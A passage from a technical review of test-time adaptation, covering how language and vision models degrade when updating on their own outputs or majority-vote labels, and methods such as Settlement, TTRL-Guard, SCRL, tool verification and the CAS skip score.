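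Keeping the teacher fixed lowered accuracy by 17.4 points in that row, because it also held back useful adaptation. A moving teacher left accuracy at least one point below the source model's in 21 of 40 combinations of method, benchmark and batch size, while a fixed teacher did so in three. A fixed teacher therefore protects well against collapse, but it is a poor choice for a short stream on which the moving teacher works well.

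A source model can also be too weak to serve as a reference. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that a ResNet-50 classifies only 1.3% of images correctly on the hardest level of CCC, a benchmark of gradually changing corruptions. The negative flip rate over all inputs therefore can't exceed 1.3% there, even if the adapted model becomes more accurate and later updates then severely damage it. Methods that pull the weights back towards the source would also pull them towards a model that is nearly always wrong.

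### Language models that learn from their own text

A language model can learn from text it wrote itself, whereas the inputs in an image stream come from outside the model. In *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026) studied what happens when a language model keeps the updates from such text.

The models learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the loss rises by one nat, the typical probability of the right token has fallen by a factor of about 2.7.

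Most of the experiments use a small model with about 125 million parameters (125M). After each chunk of 1,024 tokens, it takes one gradient step that changes only part of its last three layers. Each stream began with eight chunks from a book, and the model then wrote 105 chunks of its own. It kept the update from every chunk under one policy, called the closed loop, and under the other it read its own chunks but discarded their updates. The researchers paused both streams at intervals to measure the loss on later passages from the same book, then restored the model's exact state so that the test couldn't affect the rest of the stream.

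The 125M model's loss on the book rose from 3.35 to 3.38 nats when updates were discarded, and to 6.39 in the closed loop, where updates were kept. The typical probability of the right next token was therefore 3.4% at the end of the stream with updates discarded and 0.17% at the end of the closed loop. Compared with discarding updates, the closed loop added 3.01 nats of loss for this model, 6.00 for a 760M model and 0.40 for a 3B model. The models had different training histories, so these results don't show how the damage depends on size. In the 125M model the damage built up slowly, and the losses under the two policies were still close after the first eight generated chunks.

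The same update rule can raise or lower a model's loss, depending on the text it learns from. Luo and colleagues updated existing weights in Qwen3-4B, an open language model, with a standard optimizer. When the model learned from text it had generated, its loss on human-written text was 1.23 nats higher than when the updates were discarded. When it learned from human-written text at the same learning rate, the loss was 0.17 nats lower.

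### Separating feedback from the text itself

A model's own text might be poor training material even without a feedback loop. To test this, Luo and colleagues had a frozen copy of the original model write all the chunks while a separate copy learned from them. The learner still updated after each chunk, but its updates could no longer affect the text it learned from next. The extra loss fell from 3.01 to 0.05 nats in the 125M model and from 6.00 to 0.07 nats in the 760M model.

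Freezing the writer is much like fixing the teacher in an image stream, because in both cases the learner's mistakes stop feeding into its later training signal. The experiment also shows why distance from the original weights is a poor measure of harm. In a matched comparison, the learner with a frozen writer moved 1.4%, and the closed-loop model moved only 0.9%. A model that learned from human text moved 1.8% and improved.

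A second control holds the text fixed. The researchers recorded the degraded text from a closed loop and ran another copy of the model on it twice from the same starting state, once without updates and once with the updates kept. Without updates, the loss on human text rose by 1.61 nats because the degraded text was still in the model's attention window, the recent text it can consult directly. With updates, the loss rose by 3.87 nats, so the updates added 2.27 nats. In the 3B model, they added 0.19 nats, with a 95% interval of 0.10 to 0.33.

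### Keeping or discarding one update

These results combine the effects of many updates. To isolate one, Luo and colleagues copied the weights and attention state just before a generated chunk. Both copies processed the chunk, but only one kept its update. The researchers then compared the two copies' losses on that chunk and on the next human-written passage. They repeated this at four positions in streams with different histories:

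| What happened earlier in the stream | Effect of keeping on loss for the generated chunk | Effect of keeping on loss for the next human passage |
|---|---|---|
| Updates from generated text discarded | −0.137 nats | +0.0045 nats |
| Updates kept, text from a frozen model | −0.145 | +0.0018 |
| Updates kept, text from the adapting model | −0.035 | +0.0381 |

On average, every kind of update improved the fit to its own chunk and worsened prediction of the human passage. The closed-loop updates improved the fit least and did the most harm, but even the updates that fitted their own chunk best did slight harm. In the closed loop, the average harm grew from 0.006 nats at the first position to 0.113 nats at the last.

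A better fit is no reason to keep an update because a small gradient step produces it almost by definition. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the chunk, h the gradient of the loss on another passage, and η the step size. The step changes the weights by −ηg, so the two losses change by about

change on the chunk ≈ −η · |g|²

change on the other passage ≈ −η · (g · h)

The first expression can't be positive. The second is negative only if the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, meaning that their cosine is positive. In the closed loop of the 125M model, the average cosine between the gradients for generated and human text was −0.09, compared with +0.48 for two human passages. Learning the generated text therefore tended to make the model slightly worse at predicting the human text.

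Luo and colleagues also used the second gradient and the actual weight change to predict the harm from each of 96 closed-loop updates. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the measured harm. This result supports the explanation, but the calculation can't serve as an early warning because it uses the same human passage on which they measured the harm.

### A few streams account for the large costs

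The rising average could mean that most late updates were harmful, or that a few were very harmful. Luo and colleagues took passages of eight generated chunks from 24 recorded streams and gave each passage to three receiving copies of the model. They defined the write cost as

write cost = loss after reading and updating − loss after reading only

and measured both losses on the same independent human text. There were 72 pairs at each position:

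| First chunk of the passage | Mean write cost | Median write cost | Costs above 0.5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0439 nats | 0.0422 nats | 0 of 72 |
| 33 | 0.1399 | 0.0039 | 3 of 72 |
| 65 | 0.4855 | 0.0047 | 9 of 72 |
| 97 | 0.7512 | 0.0064 | 12 of 72 |

At the last position, the mean harm was more than 100 times the median. The 12 large harms must have averaged at least 2 nats, since the other 60 were each 0.5 nats or less. For most pairs, keeping late updates did less harm than keeping early ones.

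All 12 harmed pairs came from four of the 24 recorded streams, each of which harmed all three receivers. The independent evidence is therefore closer to four cases in 24 than to 12 in 72, and a 95% Wilson interval for the share of harmful streams runs from 7% to 36%. Once the harm to a pair exceeded 0.5 nats, it stayed above that level at every later position tested. The researchers reset the receivers between tests, so the harm persisted because of the recorded text and not because of lasting damage to a receiver.

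### Resetting the model

A periodic reset limits how long any update can do harm. When Luo and colleagues restored the adaptable weights every eight chunks, the final gap between running the closed loop and discarding updates shrank from 3.01 to 0.17 nats. With a reset every 32 chunks, the gap was still 1.92 nats.

Resets also remove useful learning. On streams of human text, keeping updates lowered the loss by 0.085 nats, and resetting every eight chunks preserved only 0.0375 nats of that gain (44%). *TIMA* (2026) reports a related result for a memory module that learns during use. When the module was trained on the first block of a stream and then frozen, accuracy dropped sharply on the second block and stayed low.

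Whether resets help also depends on the model. On the hardest level of CCC, *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring* tested ROID, an online method, with a vision transformer. ROID reached 24.0% accuracy without resets, 23.5% with a reset every 1,000 updates and 16.0% with resets at adaptively chosen times. With a ResNet-50, adaptive resets raised accuracy from 13.9% to 15.4%, although the ResNet-50 source model was even weaker than the vision transformer's. The researchers did not identify the cause.

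Human text can also interrupt the loop without a reset. Replacing 33 of the 105 generated chunks with evenly spaced chunks of human text left about 6% of the extra loss. Grouping the same 33 human chunks into bursts left about 60%, because the model then trained on longer runs of only its own output.

### Testing an update before keeping it

Settlement, the method that Luo and colleagues propose, tests each update on independent human text before making it permanent. For current weights W, a proposed change δ and a test passage q, it calculates

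A = L(q; W) − L(q; W + δ)

where L is the loss. It keeps the change if A is zero or positive, meaning that the loss on q didn't rise. The passage can't be the text that produced the update.

On self-generated streams, Settlement accepted 22 of 936 updates in the 125M model and 18 of 312 in the 760M model. Its final loss differed from the loss with every update discarded by 0.07 and −0.02 nats respectively, and both intervals included zero. This result alone is weak evidence for the method, because a rule that rejects nearly every update will have nearly the same loss as discarding them all.

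In the more informative test, on human text, Settlement accepted 89 of 113 updates and lowered the loss by 0.053 nats compared with rejecting them all. Keeping every update lowered it by 0.045 nats, so the selection helped slightly.

Updates that pass a test individually can still do harm when combined. One variant tested 113 updates separately against the same starting weights. All 113 passed, but adding them together made the loss 1.09 nats higher than it was with no updates. Settlement avoids this by testing each update on top of those it has already accepted.

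Settlement needs text that is known to be human-written. If a system also knows reliably which updates came from generated text, it can discard those updates instead, which gave a slightly lower loss than Settlement (3.807 against 3.820). When 39% of the labels identifying the source of each update were wrong, Settlement did better than discarding.

### From nats to flipped answers

If a retained update raises the loss on later inputs by 0.75 nats, we can't tell from that figure how many correct answers it turned wrong. When the probability of the right answer falls from 90% to 50.1%, the loss rises by 0.59 nats, but the top answer stays the same. In a choice between two answers, a fall from 51% to 49% makes the top answer wrong while raising the loss by only 0.04 nats.

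Luo and colleagues come closest to counting right and wrong outcomes in two tests of agents, models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, Qwen3-4B fully met 16.0% of 150 shopping goals without updates. After it learned from its own actions in a closed loop, it met an average of 10.5% over five runs. On average, it must have failed at least eight goals per run that it had met without updates, a third of its earlier successes. Yet the average reward, which gives partial credit, rose from 0.33 to 0.44, so the reward alone would not have shown the loss.

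Settlement met 18.5% of the goals by testing updates on a few validation tasks. That figure may be somewhat too high, because the validation goals could overlap with the final ones.

The damage was greater in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. A 27-billion-parameter model completed 87% of 134 unseen tasks without updates, but none in two of three closed-loop runs. With Settlement it completed 90% to 91% on average, though three runs are too few to establish an improvement over making no updates.

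Model editing, which writes chosen facts into a language model, offers another partial check. Zhao and colleagues score separately whether a model learns a new fact, recalls it later and leaves unrelated answers unchanged. In all six settings they selected for one editing method, the model learned the facts but failed the requirements for both later recall and unrelated answers. These results show only whether the model met chosen thresholds, so they don't give a harm rate either.

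To link write cost to harmful flips, an evaluator would ask the copy that kept an update and the copy that discarded it the same questions, all with known answers. *MedKIT* (2026) has a suitable question set, a "sentinel pool" of up to 100 earlier cases that it rescores after every second batch of updates. The evaluator would save each answer, count the questions that only the copy without the update answered correctly, and compare that count with the write cost for the same pair of copies.

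## Language models trained at test time on their own majority answers

Harmful flips are easier to count when every question has one checkable answer, as in mathematics. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Yuxin Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a language model on such questions without the answer key. It rewards the attempts whose final answer matches the model's most common answer to that question, whereas the closed-loop models described earlier learned to predict all the text they had written.

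### How the training works

1. The model writes a set of answers to an unlabelled question, typically 64, with enough randomness that the attempts differ.
2. The most common final answer becomes the label.
3. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. A gradient step makes the attempts with a reward of 1 more likely and the others less likely.
5. The system moves to the next questions and goes through the whole set many times.

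Researchers then test the model on the same questions, this time grading its answers against the answer key. The usual score is pass@1, the average share of sampled answers that are correct.

The gradient step normally uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a share f of the attempts matches the majority answer, each matching attempt gets a weight of +√((1 − f)/f) and each of the others gets −√(f/(1 − f)). With 45% agreement, these weights are +1.11 and −0.90. If the majority answer is wrong, every correct attempt gets the negative weight.

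Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *What If Consensus Lies?* that this rule gives the largest weights to the weakest majorities. An attempt in a 20% majority gets a weight of +2.0, while one in a 90% majority gets +0.33. When all attempts agree, the weights are zero and the model learns nothing more from that question.

Like entropy minimization, TTRL reinforces what the model already tends to predict. If the correct answer is the most probable one, training on that question alone will usually strengthen it. The majority answer can still become wrong because of an unlucky set of samples or updates from other questions. If a wrong answer is the most probable one, the majority answer is already wrong, but training can still harm a user who receives a single sampled answer. The chance that this answer is correct might fall from 40% to almost zero.

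### Why more samples don't correct a wrong majority

Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. The other 15% of its attempts end in many different rare answers. If the system breaks ties at random, the chance of choosing each label is approximately:

| Samples | Wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 67% | 33% |
| 256 | 81% | 19% |
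| 1,024 | 96% | 4% |

A larger sample makes the majority answer more likely to match the model's most probable answer, which in this case is wrong. If the two percentages were swapped, the same increase in samples would raise the chance of a correct label from 67% to 96%.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these effects for questions with two possible answers. Let B be 1 if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let V be the probability that the majority of a sample differs from the most probable answer. The probability of a wrong label is then

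U = B + (1 − 2B) · V

This equals V when the most probable answer is right and 1 − V when it is wrong. Wang and colleagues call B the population-majority bias and V the finite-rollout variation, a rollout being one sampled attempt. With m samples and a probability ρ of a correct attempt,

V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

For ρ = 0.4, V is at most 28% with 64 samples and at most 0.6% with 256, so more samples make the label almost certainly wrong. The number of matching answers indicates how stable the label is, but the model can't use it to tell whether B is 0 or 1 without outside information.

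Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem using Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on AIME 2025, a set of 30 difficult competition problems. As training continued, almost all of the model's attempts at a given problem came to produce the same answer, but the majority answers used as labels remained almost entirely wrong. Accuracy fell from only 0.8% to zero.

The same model lost much more accuracy on 1,351 mathematics questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, falling from 39.5% to 10.9% with TTRL. A larger model from the same family improved from 72.4% to 76.1%. This fits the idea that majority labels help when a model is usually right, though the results don't isolate that cause.

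### Six outcomes for each problem

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed each problem through training. They measured its label accuracy, which they define as the share of sampled responses that match the correct answer. The starting value is an average over the first three checkpoints (saved stages of training), and the final value is an average over the last five. They sorted the problems into six categories:

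| Category | Label accuracy at the start | Label accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Always Right | At least 70% | At least 60% |
| Degraded | At least 50% | More than 20 points lower |
| Learned | Below 15% | At least 50% |
| Marginal Degraded | 15% to 70% | More than 15 points lower |
| Marginal Stable | 15% to 70% | Any rise, or a fall of at most 15 points |
| Always Wrong | Below 15% | Below 50% |

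Across three models tested on MATH-500 and AIME 2025, Lin and colleagues classed 21.6% of problems as Degraded and 0.7% as Learned. They conclude that TTRL mostly sharpens answers the model could already produce, and that its average gains hide widespread damage.

The results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, differ greatly between models:

| Model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after TTRL | Degraded | Learned |
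|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43.9% | 52.1% | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.2% | 81.0% | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.9% | 89.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The overall Degraded share of 21.6% depends heavily on Llama. The three models and two benchmarks give 1,590 combinations of model and problem, so about 343 were Degraded. Llama on MATH-500 accounted for 269 of these, or 78%. For the two Qwen models alone, about 7% of combinations were Degraded.

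The 31-to-1 ratio also uses a looser definition of harm than of benefit. A fall from 75% to 50% counts as Degraded, but a rise from 20% to 95% counts as Marginal Stable. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose by 36 points although only 0.4% of problems counted as Learned, so that category misses most of the improvement. The baseline may also hide some of the improvement, because it averages several early checkpoints and can include gains from the first updates.

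### The period when correct answers still win votes

Lin and colleagues also examined when the damage occurred. For Llama on MATH-500, they measured how often the correct answer won the vote on problems that ended up Degraded or Always Wrong. This share fell from about 58% to almost zero by the final third of training. They call the early period, when correct answers can still win, the correct-answer extinction window. It covered about the first third of training on MATH-500 and ended sooner on the harder AIME problems.

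Once a wrong answer wins the majority vote, the update makes it more common in the next sample and so more likely to win again. This feedback makes recovery difficult. Lin and colleagues found that Degraded problems rarely became stably correct later in training.

One warning signal is a flip rate that needs no labels. For a single problem, it is the share of the last five training steps at which the majority answer changed. Unlike the harmful flip rate, it counts every change, whether the answers are right or wrong. If the majority answers over six steps are 12, 15, 12, 12, 15 and 15, the answer changed at three of five steps, so the flip rate is 60%.

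In Llama's run on MATH-500, the correct answer made up 41.1% of samples while flip rates were high and 3.3% after they collapsed. But a low flip rate can mean either that the model settled on a wrong answer or that it was consistently right from the start. Lin and colleagues therefore also record whether a problem's majority answer has ever been unstable. Even with this record, they can't distinguish unstable problems that settle on the right answer from those that settle on a wrong one.

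### TTRL-Guard

Lin and colleagues propose a method, TTRL-Guard, that uses the flip rate to change how the model learns from each problem:

- **Smaller updates.** The weight of a problem's update falls as its flip rate rises. At a flip rate of 40%, the basic weight is 0.8, and it falls to 0.56 if more than 60% of the current attempts also agree.
- **Rewards for minority answers.** While the flip rate is above 30%, any other answer with at least eight votes gets a small reward. This can keep a correct minority answer alive, but it rewards frequent wrong answers too.
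- **Skipped updates.** If a problem was once contested and most attempts now agree, the system skips its update 70% of the time. It skips at most a quarter of the problems at each step.

The method's combined training objective applies the smaller weights to the loss. Applying them to the rewards would not work under GRPO. Multiplying all the rewards for a problem by 0.8, for example, would change nothing, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would cancel the factor.

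For Llama on MATH-500, TTRL-Guard cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% under plain TTRL to 28.0%. Excluding Marginal Degraded problems, the Degraded share fell from 53.8% to 24.0%. Pass@1 rose from 52.1% to 57.3%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the Degraded share fell from 13.8% to 3.8%, while pass@1 rose only from 81.0% to 82.0%.

Lin and colleagues argue that the improvement comes from controlling answer changes during the early window, because the flip rates differ before the accuracies do. This timing is weak evidence of causation, since the method also changes the rewards and skips updates. They also find that the best settings vary between datasets, and that the method can do little when a model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

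### Do the degraded problems fit the rise in accuracy?

The Degraded share is not a harmful flip rate, because a problem can count as Degraded without its majority answer changing. If the correct answer's share falls from 80% to 55%, for example, the problem is Degraded even though the majority answer is still right. Some harmful flips also fall outside the category. If the correct answer falls from 45% to 31% while a wrong answer rises from 40% to 60%, the majority answer goes from right to wrong, but the problem counts as Marginal Stable.

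The voting results do suggest that many of Llama's majority answers became wrong. Its average label accuracy on Degraded problems also fell by 63 points, far more than the 20 required. But losses of this size can't be reconciled with the reported rise in pass@1. Multiplying each category's share by its average change gives:

| Category | Share of problems | Average change in label accuracy | Effect on overall accuracy |
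|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded | 53.8% | −63 points | −33.9 points |
| Marginal Degraded | 6.4% | −31 | −2.0 |
| Marginal Stable | 0.4% | −5 | 0.0 |
| Stable Always Right | 2.8% | −4 | −0.1 |
| Learned | 0.2% | +76 | +0.2 |
| Always Wrong | 36.4% | 0 | 0.0 |

In total, the categories imply a fall of about 36 points, yet pass@1 rose by 8.2. Both figures are meant to measure the change in the share of correct answers on the same 500 problems. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B conflict in a similar way, since the categories imply a fall of about 9 points but the reported pass@1 rose by 3.8. With TTRL-Guard, the categories imply that Llama lost about 18 points, while pass@1 rose by 13.4.

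Lin and colleagues write that Llama's pass@1 stayed stable or improved slightly as the problems degraded, which is evidence against the gap coming from a high pass@1 in the middle of training followed by a collapse. Different starting points can't explain the gap either, because with these categories and average changes, Llama's final label accuracy could be at most about 31%, and the reported figure is 52.1%.

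Wang and colleagues' results also suggest less damage. They trained the same Llama model on MATH-500 with majority labels, but used a different learning rule, direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The model kept or regained about 90% of the problems that its initial majority had solved. In contrast, at least 85% of the problems that started with a label accuracy of 50% or more in Lin and colleagues' results ended up Degraded. The different learning rules and measures could explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it.

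Majority-vote training can harm individual answers, but the claim that it made Llama's answers worse on over half of the problems while raising accuracy needs to be checked by recounting. The four-outcome table would show how many majority answers went from right to wrong, and repeated sampling would show how the chance that a single answer is correct changed.

### Abstaining from weak majorities

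A system can avoid some wrong labels by not assigning one when the vote is close. Yan and colleagues' method, SCRL, accepts a majority label only if the top answer has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the next answer by more than 12.5 percentage points. It would usually abstain in the earlier example, where the expected split is 45% to 40%. But it would still accept a confident error, such as a wrong answer that wins by 60% to 20%.

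SCRL also penalizes answers that are probably wrong. It gives an attempt a negative reward if its answer got less than 12.5% of the votes and the model was more uncertain than average when producing it. Yan and colleagues found that these negative labels were almost always correct on AMC, a set of 83 competition problems.

With 32 samples per question, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on AIME 2025 was 1.9% without training, 2.6% with TTRL and 8.4% with SCRL. SCRL's gain over TTRL amounts to fewer than two of the 30 problems. SCRL scored 3.9% without the voting thresholds and 1.2% without the negative labels, so abstention alone didn't produce the gain. On AMC, removing the thresholds raised accuracy from 41.5% to 41.8%.

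Abstaining can also discard useful labels. With Qwen2.5-3B, SCRL reached 29.5% on Minerva, a set of science problems, while TTRL reached 31.6%. Yan and colleagues suggest that SCRL abstained too often because equivalent answers written in different forms split the vote. But with a larger mathematics model, TTRL became unstable on Minerva and peaked at 14.5%, while SCRL reached 41.6%.

Training Qwen2.5-3B on AIME 2025 with TTRL raised its pass@1 on AMC from 23.2% to 27.3%, but pass@16, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, fell from 67.5% to 54.2%. This is a net loss of 11 of the 83 problems. With SCRL, pass@16 fell less, to 60.2%. Either method would help a system that returns one answer but hurt one that tries many answers and checks them.

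Wang and colleagues still train on weak majorities but make the updates more cautious. They also save the model's answer to a question when all attempts agree, and train on that saved answer if a later majority contradicts it. On the MMLU-Pro questions where TTRL cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy to 10.9%, their method raised it from 39.5% to 45.3%. Because the method has no answer key, it can also preserve a wrong answer that every attempt agreed on.

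### Checking answers with tools

Running code can add information that the vote lacks. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) use a second language model to turn each attempt into a short Python program. If the program's result matches the attempt's answer, that attempt gets extra votes, typically five instead of one. The answer with the most votes becomes the label, and training continues as in TTRL.

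The check doesn't have to be very accurate. In one test, the verifier judged 73.2% of attempts correctly and confirmed about 52% of the correct ones. The reported figures imply that it also confirmed about 24% of the wrong ones. Applied to the earlier example with 64 samples, these rates give the following expected votes:

| Answer | Attempts | Votes per attempt, on average | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|
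| Correct | 25.6 | 3.1 | 78 |
| Main wrong answer | 28.8 | 1.9 | 56 |

The correct answer now wins on average because the verifier confirms it more often. At these rates, it would still lose if the wrong answer were more than about 1.6 times as common. The calculation assumes that the verifier is no more likely to confirm this wrong answer than other wrong answers. If an attempt sets up the wrong equation and the program copies it, the code can run without errors and confirm the mistake.

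T³RL beat TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. For a small mathematics model, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024 and from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500. Verification changed the majority label for 5.4% of the AIME questions and 12.9% of the MATH-500 questions, though Liao and colleagues don't separate helpful changes from harmful ones. Giving verified attempts extra votes worked better than accepting only those attempts, because the verifier rejects many correct answers.

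The largest gain came on logic puzzles, where a solver can check whether a proposed answer satisfies every constraint. The model scored 52.1% before training, 48.6% after TTRL and 78.5% after T³RL. Since the score fell after TTRL, TTRL must have lowered the chance of a correct answer on some puzzles. None of these comparisons gives a harmful flip rate for T³RL.

### Revising answers without changing the model

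A model can also change its answer while its weights stay fixed. In self-correction, the user or system asks the model to review its previous answer and write a new one. An evaluator can count harmful and beneficial flips between the two answers, as they would after a weight update.

Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, counted how often six models changed correct answers to wrong ones, and wrong answers to correct ones, over up to five rounds of revision. When the models wrote their own answers, early revisions often corrected mistakes, but later ones increasingly replaced correct answers with wrong ones. When the models chose from a fixed list of options, they seldom changed their answers, which protected correct choices but left most wrong ones uncorrected.

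Voting over several revised answers can limit the damage from bad revisions. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had a model generate eight solutions, then criticize and correct each one over four rounds before a vote. They found that revisions often went wrong, but isolated errors were usually outvoted. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0% with this method and 29.4% with a vote among eight unrevised solutions.

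The comparison doesn't give both methods the same amount of computation, because each revised solution needs 13 calls to the model and an unrevised one needs only one. More rounds didn't always help. With eight solutions, the same model's accuracy on a 40-question AMC set was 32.5% after four rounds and 27.5% after five, a net difference of two questions that could easily be due to chance.

Repeated revision without a reliable check can do considerable net harm. Li, Wu and Boulet (2026) tested three rounds of Self-Refine on nine benchmarks in *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm*. GPT-3.5's average accuracy was 50.4% with Self-Refine and 61.2% when it reasoned step by step from a few worked examples. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 52.6% and 64.2%, respectively. If the answers before revision were as accurate as the step-by-step ones, revision turned at least 10.8% of GPT-3.5's answers and 11.6%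 of Llama-3.1-8B's from correct to wrong, averaged across the benchmarks.

Li and colleagues got better results by regenerating only the answers that the models judged to be wrong. GPT-3.5 then averaged 69.9% and Llama 68.1%. But the models also had access to a collection of past mistakes and corrections, which the researchers had built from labelled training questions using a stronger model. The gain therefore doesn't show that a model can reliably find its own errors without outside help.

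## Predicting without labels which inputs an update will harm

A deployed system has no labels, so it can't count harmful flips as an evaluator does. To avoid them, it needs a signal it can compute from its inputs and the model's outputs. Researchers have proposed many such signals, but a signal that predicts whether an update will change a prediction doesn't necessarily predict whether that change will be harmful.

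### Change, harm and cost

A signal might predict whether an update will change the answer. A system that has already run the update can compare the answers from before and after, so this prediction is mainly useful for saving computation. A signal might instead predict whether the change will be for the worse. Or it might predict whether adapting to an input is worthwhile, which depends on how often adaptation helps and harms similar inputs and on how long it takes.

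Harm is the hardest of these to predict. Suppose the source model's answer is a, the adapted model's answer is b, and the two differ. If E stands for all the unlabelled evidence, the expected effect on accuracy is

P(label = b | E) − P(label = a | E)

Predicting harm therefore means judging which of the two models' answers is more likely to be right. Each model ranks its own answer first, so their confidence can decide between the answers only if we know how far to trust each model on this kind of input. The vote flip rate in TTRL-Guard has a similar limit, since it shows that a majority answer is unstable but not whether the model will settle on the right one.

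*When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (2026) argues that researchers should first ask whether the evidence available before adaptation is enough to determine the best action, and only then try to build a better selector. For a single image, it often isn't enough, because two photographs can produce identical probabilities, both before and after the update, and have different correct labels. A selector can then learn only which outcome is more common among inputs with the same evidence, and for that it needs labelled examples or an assumption in their place.

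### Cross-Augmentation Similarity

Jiang and colleagues call their score for deciding which images to skip Cross-Augmentation Similarity (CAS). It measures how well a model's predictions for altered views of an image agree with its prediction for the original. It uses the six most confident of TPT's 64 views. Let p₀ be the class probabilities for the original image and pᵢ those for view i. Let aᵢ be 1 if the view and the original have the same top class, and 0 otherwise. Then

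CAS = Σᵢ aᵢ · cos(pᵢ, p₀) / Σᵢ cos(pᵢ, p₀)

where both sums run over the six views and cos is the cosine similarity. If CAS is below a threshold, the system adapts to the image. Otherwise it skips adaptation and outputs CLIP's zero-shot prediction.

The pseudocode in the paper's appendix instead divides by the number of agreeing views, Σᵢ aᵢ, so the score is the average similarity among those views alone.

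The difference is large. Suppose CLIP gives the original image a 60% probability of showing a cat and 40% a dog. Each selected view is either 90% cat, which has a cosine similarity of 0.89 to the original, or 90% dog, with a similarity of 0.64:

| Six selected views | CAS by the equation | CAS by the pseudocode |
|---|---|---|
| Six cat | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Four cat, two dog | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| One cat, five dog | 0.22 | 0.89 |

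The pseudocode gives all three images the same score, and it would divide by zero if no view agreed with the original. The equation has a smaller flaw, which is that it gives exactly 1 when all six views agree, however much their probabilities differ. Jiang and colleagues include similarity because adaptation may help when views share a label but have different probabilities.

The published results probably come from the equation or something close to it. On ImageNet and four of its variants, counting the agreeing views separated the images almost as well as CAS did, which would be surprising if one agreeing view could score as high as six.

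The example also shows why agreement should predict whether an update changes the answer. With four cat views and two dog views, the average prediction is 63% cat, so TPT pushes the model further towards the answer it already gives. With one cat view and five dog views, the average is 77% dog, and the answer may well flip. That flip is beneficial if the animal is a dog and harmful if it is a cat, but CAS is 0.22 in both cases.

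### How much adaptation CAS can save

One of the two measures Jiang and colleagues use to evaluate CAS is AUC, the area under the ROC curve. Here, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen image that didn't benefit from adaptation has a higher score than a randomly chosen image that did. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. With TPT on ImageNet and its variants, CAS had an average AUC of 89.42%, compared with 60.88% for MCM, a confidence score based on how well an image matches the text descriptions of the categories.

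The other measure, which they call accuracy expectation with a triangular prior (AEP), averages accuracy over every possible skip ratio s, the share of images that the system doesn't adapt to:

AEP = ∫₀¹ acc(s) · 2(1 − s) ds

The weight 2(1 − s) falls as the skip ratio s rises, so skip ratios below 50% receive three quarters of the total weight. Jiang and colleagues chose it because a slightly larger loss of accuracy is acceptable when a system saves more computation.

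Random skipping provides a check on this measure. Skipping images at random loses the benefit of adaptation in proportion to the number skipped, so accuracy falls linearly and AEP should equal full-adaptation accuracy minus a third of the gain from adapting. On ImageNet, TPT raised accuracy from 66.72% to 68.88%, which implies an AEP of 68.16% for random skipping. The measured AEP was 68.19%, while CAS reached 69.00%.

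CAS's advantage is much smaller in AEP than in AUC. Averaged over ImageNet and its variants, AEP was 62.44% for CAS, 61.66% for MCM and 61.31% for random skipping. With SigLIP, another vision-language model, CAS had an average AUC of 93.03%, but its AEP was only 0.27 points above that of random skipping. Choosing the right inputs to adapt made little difference because most adaptations don't affect accuracy.

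Skipping 85% of adaptations on ImageNet cut total running time from 7.76 to 2.55 hours. Accuracy was 69.03%, slightly above the 68.88% from adapting to every image. The system still has to run CLIP on all 64 views to compute the score, which takes 1.65 hours. Skipping therefore saves less time for methods that do little work beyond this. It saves about 17% for STS, which adjusts only a small number of parameters, and 8% for ZERO.

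### Does CAS find the harmful cases?

The AUC can't answer this, because Jiang and colleagues pool harmful cases with negligible ones. The pooled figure is a weighted average of two separate AUCs:

AUC = w · AUC(harmful vs beneficial) + (1 − w) · AUC(negligible vs beneficial)

where w is the harmful share of the pool. In the earlier ImageNet example, with 5% beneficial and 2.84% harmful cases, harmful cases would make up 3% of the pool. CAS had an AUC of 91.1% on ImageNet. It could reach that figure with an AUC of 92.4% for negligible cases and only 50%, no better than guessing, for harmful ones.

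The accuracy after skipping is more informative. Skipping adaptation on an image prevents any harmful flip, but also any beneficial one. Accuracy rose by 0.15 points with 85% of adaptations skipped, so CAS prevented more harmful flips than beneficial ones, but the difference was only 0.15% of all images. At the rates above, CAS could have produced this difference by preventing about 5% of the harmful flips and none of the beneficial ones, or 80% of the harmful flips and 42% of the beneficial ones. CAS therefore either prevented few harmful flips or prevented almost as many beneficial ones.

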